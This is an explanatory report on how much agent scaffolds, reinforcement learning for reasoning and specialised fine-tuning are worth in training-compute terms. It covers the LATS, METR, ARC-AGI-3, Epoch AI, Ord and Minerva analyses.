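A scaffold is the software that manages a model's steps, memory, tools and retries, and a model running inside one is usually called an agent. A scaffold can help even when all of the model's first answers are wrong, because it shows the model the result of a failed attempt and lets it try again. Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG of one scaffold at above 10 on a programming test and about 400 on a question-answering test. The first estimate is plausible but rough, and the second is close to meaningless. In tests on 2025 and 2026 models, gains from scaffolds ranged from zero to about 80 percentage points, but none of these results converts into training compute.

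### How LATS searches

The scaffold behind both estimates is LATS, which Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, built on top of a simpler one called ReAct. In ReAct the model writes a thought, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result and repeats. It follows a single path, so an early mistake can spoil the whole attempt. LATS keeps a tree of partial attempts and can return to any of them, since going back only means giving the model the earlier text again. It repeats six operations:

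1. Selection: software picks a promising point in the tree.
2. Expansion: the model proposes several next actions from that point, usually five, and the software carries them out and records the results.
3. Evaluation: the model reads each result and scores how well that attempt is going. The software combines this with a second score, which is higher for actions the model proposed more than once.
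4. Simulation: the agent keeps going from the best-scoring point until it reaches an end, such as a submitted answer.
5. Backpropagation: the software uses the outcome to update the average value of every point on the path.
6. Reflection: if the attempt failed, the model writes down what went wrong and what to try instead, and later attempts have this note in their prompts.

The search stops when an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. Selection uses a formula from game-playing programs:

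UCT = V + w × √(ln N_parent / N)

V is the average value of a point so far, N is the number of visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to the point before it, and w sets how much the search explores. With w = 1, a point with an average value of 0.6 after eight visits scores about 1.12, and a neighbour with a value of 0.4 after one visit scores about 1.88. The search tries the neighbour next, because one visit gives only a rough estimate of its real value.

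LATS involves no training, so its gains come from extra calls to the model and the feedback it collects. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, GPT-3.5 scored 63% with LATS and 37% when Zhou and colleagues removed the model's own scores. Removing the reflections instead lowered the result only to 58%.

### A gain above 10 on HumanEval

HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems with hidden tests. For this benchmark, Zhou and colleagues used a version of LATS without the simulation step, in which each action is a complete program. The model first writes four tests for the problem, and a program's value is the share of these tests it passes. The model then writes five programs in each of eight rounds, with earlier test results in its prompt. Finally, the researchers run the program with the highest value on the hidden tests.

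| Model | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | step-by-step prompt | 46.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | ReAct | 56.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Reflexion (retry after written reflection) | 68.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | LATS | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 | plain prompt | 80.1% |
| GPT-4 | Reflexion | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 | LATS | 92.7% |

GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 without it, so Davidson and colleagues put the CEG above 10, again using their rough estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. But the 3.7-point lead is only six problems and could easily be due to chance, which makes "about 10" safer than "above 10". A straight line through GPT-3.5's step-by-step score and GPT-4's plain score gives a similar CEG of about 13.

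By the same line, LATS is worth only about 2.4 times the compute for GPT-4, where it added 12.6 points. That is probably too low, because GPT-4 had little room left to improve on this test. Reflexion, which has no search tree, accounted for 10.9 of those points, so most of GPT-4's gain came from running tests and trying again.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the scaffold uses about 80 times the inference compute of a single answer. They multiplied eight rounds by five programs per round by two calls for each program, one to write it and one to reflect on it, assuming both calls take the same number of tokens. The figure could be lower if the search often stops early, or higher because later prompts also contain earlier test results.

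### Why the HotpotQA figure of 400 is so uncertain

On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 scored 32% with ReAct and 71% with the best version of LATS, which first tries to answer from memory and searches Wikipedia only if that fails. To convert the 39-point gain, Davidson and colleagues took the slope of scores against training compute from Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, who had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 HotpotQA questions. GPT-4 scored about 15 points higher, which gives

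CEG = 10^(39/15) ≈ 400

A straight line fits any two points, so the data can't show whether the relationship is linear. The result also changes greatly with the choice of prompt. Chen and colleagues tested three prompts, and any of them could have been used to calculate the slope.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Difference | CEG for a 39-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 22.4 | 37.2 | 14.8 | about 430 |
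| Step by step | 28.0 | 45.0 | 17.0 | about 200 |
| ReAct | 31.4 | 42.0 | 10.6 | about 4,800 |

The review used the first row, although its LATS baseline was a ReAct score. Using ReAct for both would have been more consistent and multiplied the estimate by 12. Using the version of LATS built on ReAct alone, which scored 63%, would have lowered it to about 120.

A CEG of 400 also requires extending the line far beyond the data, to a plain model trained with about 8e26 FLOP, 40 times the estimate for GPT-4.

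A larger problem is that the agents received help a plain model doesn't get. When an agent submitted an answer, the test environment reported whether it was right, and LATS could keep searching after a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues gave the same feedback to the methods they compared, which is reasonable for their purpose of studying how well agents use good feedback. But a user with a real question has no answer key, so part of the 39 points comes from being told when to try again. With only 100 questions, each score is also uncertain by about five points either way.

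### Scaffolds without an estimate

Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for two other scaffolds because there was too little data. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) also searches a tree, but its branches are steps of reasoning and it gets no feedback from outside the model. One task is the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The model proposes several such steps and rates each new position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the search continues from the best ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this method takes more than 100 times the compute of one step-by-step solution.

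The technique greatly improved results on its three tasks, the other two being creative writing and small crosswords. All three were new, so there was no record of how plain models of different sizes performed on them, which is needed to estimate how much extra training compute would give the same improvement.

*Parsel* (2022) applies a similar idea to programming. A language model breaks a problem into small functions described in ordinary language, and a code model writes several versions of each. Software then searches for a combination that passes the tests. For example, eight versions each of five functions give 32,768 possible programs from 40 short pieces of code. Parsel solved 25.5% of APPS, a set of programming problems, while neither AlphaCode nor OpenAI's Codex exceeded 14.5%. Converting the 11-point difference into training compute would need the same kind of record.

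The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is undefined for tasks that a bare model cannot attempt, such as browsing the web, because more data wouldn't help. This is also true of the tasks performed by two scaffolds for GPT-4. Voyager plays Minecraft by writing code for each skill and saving it for later use, and another system controls laboratory equipment and synthesises chemicals.

Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent scaffolds on the same task. METR did this with GPT-4 in a 2024 experiment and found no significant difference. Such a comparison measures how much a better scaffold adds to a basic one, and developers now face the same choice between scaffolds.

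### Claude Code and Codex against simple loops

METR made a similar comparison with newer models in February 2026. It measured time horizons, where a model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold. Claude Code and Codex are the programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and each company has optimised its scaffold for its own models. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, others propose actions, and others compare the proposals to choose which one to carry out.

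Neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a significantly longer time horizon than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR recalculated the comparisons on many random resamples of the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, which is a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which if anything favours Triframe. Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed its result.

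The test could have missed a modest difference, and METR thinks small changes to its set-up might somewhat improve the commercial scaffolds' performance. These scaffolds are also built for working with a person. In many runs GPT-5 ended by offering to do more, though there was no user. Opus 4.5 sometimes followed its to-do list to the end even after the plan had turned out badly.

Preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. If so, a scaffold's value depends on the model as well as the task and can't be given as a single number.

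### Two harnesses for the same games

The effect was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for OpenAI's model in two harnesses (scaffolds). The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long.

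| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The usual headline compares 62.7% with 99.9%, but these are each harness's best scores and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The adapter also cost less every time. On games the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

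OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored so much lower with the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found an effect in the same direction.

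METR's null result is compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 result because the scaffolds supplied different things. METR's simple loops already let the model act, see the result and continue. Claude Code and Codex added longer instructions, to-do lists, a better editing tool and, in Claude Code, helper copies of the model. A strong 2025 model could apparently plan its work without most of that. The ARC-AGI-3 adapter gave Astra access to its own earlier reasoning, which even a more skilled model couldn't recover once the software had deleted it. LATS also gave GPT-3.5 things it wouldn't have when giving a single answer, namely test results and further attempts.

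On this reading, the adapter's gain comes mostly from removing a handicap. OpenAI trained its models to work with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness tests them under unfamiliar conditions. ARC Prize defends it as a common interface for comparing developers, and argues that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. Both scores are useful, provided models are compared under the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

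Models also can't give themselves access to tools. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute, a government body that tests leading models, found that better scaffolding consistently improved results on its cyber evaluations by giving models more access to tools.

### Holding the spending fixed

A scaffold that uses 80 times the compute should be compared with other ways of using that compute. Zhou and colleagues made such a comparison on HotpotQA, giving several methods 250 samples per question. ReAct scored 42% with 250 separate attempts, and LATS scored 63% with 50 attempts and five options at each step. The search therefore added about 21 points over repeated sampling, though the agent learned whether each answer was right. The methods were matched on the number of samples, but the number of tokens per sample may differ.

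Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds by price, using results for 18 models on several agent benchmarks. In the strongest cases, replacing a general scaffold with one designed for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. This is a saving in inference, so it isn't comparable to a CEG of 100. After controlling for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model.

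The effects varied across benchmarks and models. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, a specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Claude Code did exceptionally well with Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, which seems to contradict METR's finding. But the general scaffold in that comparison makes the model take every action by writing Python, and it may be a weaker baseline than ReAct. The specialised scaffolds may also be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to work as well elsewhere.

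*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026), a company preprint, makes the boldest recent claim. Its method leaves the main model unchanged and searches for a program of small, checkable steps to run around it. On a programming test and a test of tool use in conversation, models with about 30 billion parameters beat frontier models roughly ten times their size by 13.6 points on average. As in the LATS result, a smaller model in a scaffold overtook a larger one, but here the models come from different families. Some of the steps also use small language models fine-tuned for the purpose, so the gain combines scaffolding with extra training. The arrangement of the steps clearly mattered, because choosing programs at random from the same valid set, with the same search budget, cut the median score from 65.6% to 17.5%.

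## How much is reinforcement learning for reasoning worth?

Developers turn a model into a reasoning model by training it further with reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding chains of thought that end in correct answers. Epoch AI estimates a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 for OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025, with individual estimates from 1 to 100. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, which use more compute every time the model answers. Estimates of how much of the gain depends on this extra length range from half to nine tenths.

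### The training loop

Training for reasoning usually replaces the reward model that InstructGPT used with an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the known answer or whether a program passes its tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems by repeating four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution per answer.
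2. Software checks each final answer and gives it a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. For each problem, the software subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from the reward of each one. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

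Suppose four of the 16 answers to a problem are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. The loop therefore needs a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

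Answers tend to get longer during training. Khatri and colleagues cut off overlong reasoning by inserting a phrase that ends it, while Meta's developers penalize thinking time.

### Epoch AI's estimates

In August 2025 Epoch AI applied the curve-fitting method to reasoning models. It fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The baseline was GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably built o1 from. For o1 at its high reasoning setting, the CEG on GPQA Diamond was about 9.

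A sigmoid can be written as

P = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where P is the score, x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, L is the ceiling, m is the midpoint and k is the steepness. Solving for x gives

x = m + (1/k) × ln(P / (L − P))

On an invented curve with L = 100 and k = 1, a plain model that scores 50 is at the midpoint. A reasoning model that scores 75 has a CEG of about 13, and one that scores 95 has a CEG of about 880.

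Epoch AI repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3, and on two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition. It also made estimates for Anthropic's Claude models. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The GPT models had a larger CEG on the mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, but the Claude models had a smaller one.

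Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning is plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. The Transformer's gains in small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues fall within the same range, so either could be the bigger advance.

The main weakness is the shortage of data. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models with known scores and compute to fit a curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Epoch AI had no compute estimates for Gemini. DeepSeek's pair has a further problem because the company trained its plain model, V3, partly on outputs from an early version of its reasoning model, R1. Even the OpenAI pairs are guesses. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, in which case part of o3's gain over GPT-4o came from a better starting model rather than from reasoning training.

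One error probably makes the estimates too low. Later GPT models scored higher partly because OpenAI had found better pretraining methods. Fitting the curve as if compute caused the whole improvement makes it rise too steeply, so a given score corresponds to too little compute.

Epoch AI also compared reasoning and plain models on the other benchmarks in its collection. Scores were essentially unchanged on about 10% of them, a CEG of about 1, and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the rest. Scores barely rose on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative writing. The share of real tasks with no gain is probably higher than 10%, because benchmarks mostly have answers that software can check, as do the problems used in this training.

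### Better training or longer thinking?

Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the gain from reasoning training from the gain from longer thinking, because users can turn the model's "extended thinking" on or off. It assumed that Anthropic made the model by giving reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under that assumption, the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 with extended thinking off measures the effect of the training, and the further improvement with it on measures the effect of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. CEGs multiply, so an even split of a total CEG of 10 means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

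The split rests on two guesses. Anthropic called the new model an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fits Epoch AI's assumption but doesn't rule out other changes. The effects of any such changes would be counted as effects of reasoning training. The comparison also assumes that the new model with extended thinking off thought no longer than the old one, but it wrote two to three times as many tokens. Turning extended thinking on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

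Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, takes answer length into account. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell only slightly below that line. The small gap is what training added at equal length, and the rest of the improvement came from answers up to 30 times as long. In percentage points, his readings were:

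| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Converting the first two rows with the slopes that Epoch AI measured across many developers' models gives a total CEG of about 100 for each, the top of Epoch AI's range. On MATH Level 5, training at equal answer length contributes a factor of about 2.3 and longer answers a factor of about 44. On GPQA Diamond, the factors are about 6 and 18. The total is as uncertain as the split, and it changes considerably with the baseline curve.

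Longer answers would not have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly as much, because reinforcement learning taught the reasoning model to use them productively. How the gain is split between training and longer answers therefore matters mainly for who pays. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, which the developer pays once. Answers 30 times as long multiply the cost of every question by 30.

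### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord then asked how much compute further gains would take, using two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. In these charts, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord reads the second slope as half the first, so matching the 60-point gain from 100 times more inference would take 100², or 10,000, times more RL compute.

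The figure is approximate. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times as much compute. A later OpenAI chart shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold from o1 to o3, which implies about 7,400 times as much for the same 60-point gain.

To compare this with pretraining, Ord used two earlier studies, one of them on board games. The studies estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute improves a system about as much as 100 times more training compute. Combined with his own rate, that makes a millionfold increase in RL compute worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.

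At the same rates, 10 times more RL compute would be worth about 2.2 times the pretraining compute, and answers 30 times as long would be worth about 10 times the pretraining compute. The tenfold figure matches Epoch AI's central estimate, but this may be a coincidence, since results from board games may not apply to language models.

Ord expects gains of this kind, which add little to total training compute, to end soon. RL compute could grow enormously while it was a tiny part of the total, but xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 showed that it already equaled pretraining compute. He allowed for a further increase of 10 or 100 times before the cost becomes prohibitive. In a version from a month earlier, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he allowed for only 10 times.

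Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that many gains come with longer answers but doubts the figure of 10,000. That figure is based on slopes read from a few points on company charts, and better training methods can make the slope steeper. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had a slope more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at much lower compute than OpenAI used. The objection is strong because if the slope doubled, matching 100 times more inference would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000 times more.

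The reply also argues that the cost of longer answers falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. That weakens Ord's argument about lasting expense, but it doesn't show how much of the original gain came from longer answers.

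### Ceilings and straight lines

A model's reasoning gain depends on how much reinforcement learning it has had, so a single CEG describes one point on a curve. Khatri and colleagues studied the shape of that curve in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For a fixed model and set of problems, they fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of held-out problems solved after RL compute C, and R₀ is the starting value. A is the ceiling, B sets the steepness, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

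The ceiling depends on details of the training method. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities, and RL is sensitive to the mismatch. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. The ceiling was also higher for a larger model.

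Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a different formula to 63 models trained on mathematics from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. If L is the share of problems the model gets wrong, then

log L = −k × log C + E

where k measures how efficiently the model learns and E sets the starting level. If k were 0.1, ten times more compute would cut the wrong answers by about a fifth. Larger models had a higher k, but the increase slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. A fit to the models up to 32 billion predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion one, and the same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

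The two formulas give different forecasts for very long runs, because the second has no ceiling short of a perfect score. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a sigmoid like Khatri's with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two curves were often almost identical within the first 200 steps. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code flattened as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts worked well for mathematics and less well for coding and planning. A short run can therefore be used to forecast performance at about twice its compute, but not to estimate the ceiling.

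Gains from training on mathematics alone often don't carry over to other subjects. Tan and colleagues found only marginal improvement on code and science questions, and their larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Google's Gemma the same mathematics training, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Epoch AI's finding that scores rose on most benchmarks therefore probably reflects the broader training that commercial developers give their models.

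A compute total is an ambiguous measure because it can be divided in different ways among generating answers, updating the model and running a model that scores the answers. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) held the total roughly fixed and varied the division. With simple automatic rewards, training reward was highest when about 72% of the compute went to updates. With a separate 7-billion-parameter model scoring each step, it was highest at about 44%. The best division also changed with model size and with the test used to judge the result. However, the best runs under the five kinds of reward differed little in accuracy, scoring between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, a spread of about eight answers.

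### Pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess

These studies start from finished models, so they can't measure what more pretraining would have achieved instead. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both pretraining and post-training in chess, where small models can play reasonably well and software can check every move.

They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games from Lichess. Then they fine-tuned each model to write out possible continuations as sequences of moves, with no ordinary language, before choosing a move. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. The main experiment covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680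 million parameters.

Within the range they tested, the share of puzzles solved on the first try followed

R(C) = R_ref + B × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where C is RL compute and R_ref is the score at a fixed reference amount, C_ref. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds B to the score. Pretraining affects both parts of the formula. Models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher R_ref, and at the largest reference amount the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.99). Models pretrained on more tokens had a larger B, with a correlation of 0.84.

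The value of reinforcement learning depends on the model it is applied to. More pretraining improves a model's performance and also makes each tenfold increase in RL compute worth more.

Shen and colleagues also looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. When the budget is small, it is better to pretrain longer, because a poorly pretrained model gains little from RL. As the budget grows, extra pretraining adds less and less, so a larger share should go to RL. At the best split, one more unit of compute helps equally in either stage. A fit to the data put the best RL share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one.

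The researchers then tested the pattern on language. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, saved 14 versions along the way, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Versions with more pretraining again reached higher scores and improved faster. This supports the link between pretraining and the returns to RL, but the experiment used only one model size and can't confirm the 5% to 32% range.

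The rising share may not hold in general either. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much simplified mathematical model of all three stages. In that model, the best share for RL could both rise and fall as the total budget grew, and it was larger when the fine-tuning examples contained more errors.

### One try or many

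In the chess experiments, RL clearly raised the share of puzzles solved on the first try. For all but the smallest model, it barely changed the share solved at least once in 16 tries, and sometimes lowered it. More pretraining often raised that share more than the same amount of compute used for RL.

Changes in the models' preferences among moves explain this. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured. A model that already finds the right move in some of its 16 tries gains nothing on the second measure by finding it more often. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes made correct moves with a probability below 5% more likely, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

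Cheng and colleagues found similar results with language models and up to 1,024 tries. Usually, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better than the untrained model with one try but worse with 1,024. The main exception was BoxNet, a reasoning task that the untrained model rarely solved. RL on mathematics raised Qwen's success on it from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

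They also compared the strategies the model used on 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the model's 16 earlier answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the model always compared pairs of positions directly before RL, while 11 of its 16 answers after RL used a faster search. The faster search might be a new ability, or one the model already had but used too rarely to appear in 16 answers.

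Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a commercial model. The model's success rates on one try and within 16 tries both rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps. However, Meta measured this on the training problems, and reports only that accuracy improved on held-out problems.

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of reasoning training depends on how many tries a user gets. If a program can check answers, as in some mathematics and coding, a model without this training may get much of the same benefit by trying many times. Multiplying the CEG for RL by the CEG for best-of-n would then count the same gain twice.

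### Newer reasoning models

As of September 2026, Epoch AI's index of its work on software progress listed no CEG estimates for reasoning models later than those from August 2025. The closest substitute is Ord's comparison of three OpenAI models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. On GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, GPT-5 matched o3's scores with about a third of the tokens o3 used.

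At Ord's exchange rates, each step was worth about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute, and the two together were worth nearly a fivefold increase. But the estimate for GPT-5 is partly circular. OpenAI has not published the model's RL compute, and Ord inferred a tenfold increase because it would fit the trend. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in ways other than RL, so some of the improvement may have come from those differences.

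A proper estimate would need the scores and training compute of several plain models from the same developer, and a plain model that the developer turned into a reasoning model. It would also need a benchmark on which the reasoning model scores well below the maximum.

CEG also needs a more careful definition, because Epoch AI divided by the plain model's training compute alone. That was reasonable when reasoning training probably added less than 20%. If a developer uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, as xAI's chart suggests for Grok 4, total training compute doubles. A reasoning model that matches a plain model with ten times its pretraining compute would then have a CEG of 10 by Epoch AI's method, but it would have used one fifth of the plain model's total training compute, rather than one tenth.

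## How much can fine-tuning on a small or specialised dataset add?

Developers can fine-tune a model on text chosen for it to imitate, such as mathematics papers, programs that run correctly or a larger model's answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that such datasets improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by about 5 to more than 67, and one of their formulas gives a multiplier of 1,200,000. Later work suggests that the amount of text matters less than its content. In a 2025 experiment, training on 817 carefully chosen problems raised a model's average score by 23 points, while training on 100,000 other problems lowered it by 18.

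### Mathematics with the formulas left in

Software that prepares web pages for pretraining often deletes the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) at Google built a corpus that kept formulas such as E = mc² intact. Its 118 GB of text included 58 GB from 1.2 million scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv and 60 GB from web pages containing mathematical notation. They then continued training Google's PaLM models on this corpus and called the resulting models Minerva.

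Minerva's corpus of technical text contained 38.5 billion tokens and made up 95% of the training text. The other 5% was general text from PaLM's pretraining. The smallest model, 8B, processed 164 billion tokens during this extra training, so it went through the technical text about four times. Its original pretraining had covered 780 billion tokens, about five times as many. For this model, the extra training was closer to a second, specialised round of pretraining than to fine-tuning on a small dataset.

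The table shows percentages of correct answers. OCWCourses has 272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses, and MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of the MMLU exam.

| Model | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 22.0 |
| PaLM 62B | 4.4 | 5.9 | 33.0 | 39.1 |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8 | 7.1 | 56.5 | 58.7 |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1 | 7.7 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
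| Minerva 8B, majority voting | 25.4 | 12.5 | 28.4 | 43.4 |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6 | 12.9 | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6 | 17.6 | 58.8 | 63.9 |

Minerva 8B beat PaLM 540B on MATH and OCWCourses, so Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on both above 540 / 8 ≈ 67. The ratio is about 63 with unrounded model sizes, and about 52 after also counting Minerva's extra training. The lead on MATH is solid because that test has 5,000 questions, but the lead on OCWCourses is about two problems. PaLM 540B was also undertrained for its size, which made it easier to beat.

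Minerva 62B scored slightly below PaLM 540B, which is about nine times larger, on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM. The gain at that size is therefore below 9, and Davidson and colleagues estimate it at about 5 on both tests.

Test problems sometimes leak into training data, so Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether Minerva 62B had memorised answers. They took the 100 MATH problems it answered most consistently and read the 250 most similar passages in the web pages it was trained on. None contained the same questions. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems and found no clear drop in accuracy. Memorised answers probably explain little of the gain.

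Fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset, the MATH benchmark's training problems, helped less. It raised PaLM 8B's score from 1.5% to 5.6% but slightly lowered Minerva 8B's, to 13.4%. The researchers concluded that ordinary fine-tuning on solved problems adds less when the model's earlier training data are better.

### How a straight line gives 1,200,000

A bound of 67 can't show how much larger the gain might be, so Davidson and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the three PaLM scores on each test. For MATH, the line is roughly

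P = 1.3 + 4.0 × log₁₀(C / C₈)

where P is the score in percent, C is training compute and C₈ is the compute used for PaLM 8B. Setting P to Minerva 8B's score of 14.1 gives log₁₀(C / C₈) = 12.8 / 4.0 = 3.2, or a CEG of about 1,600. The published figure is 1,700, and rounding explains the difference. With majority voting, P is 25.4, the logarithm is about 6.0 and the CEG is about a million. The published figure is 1,200,000.

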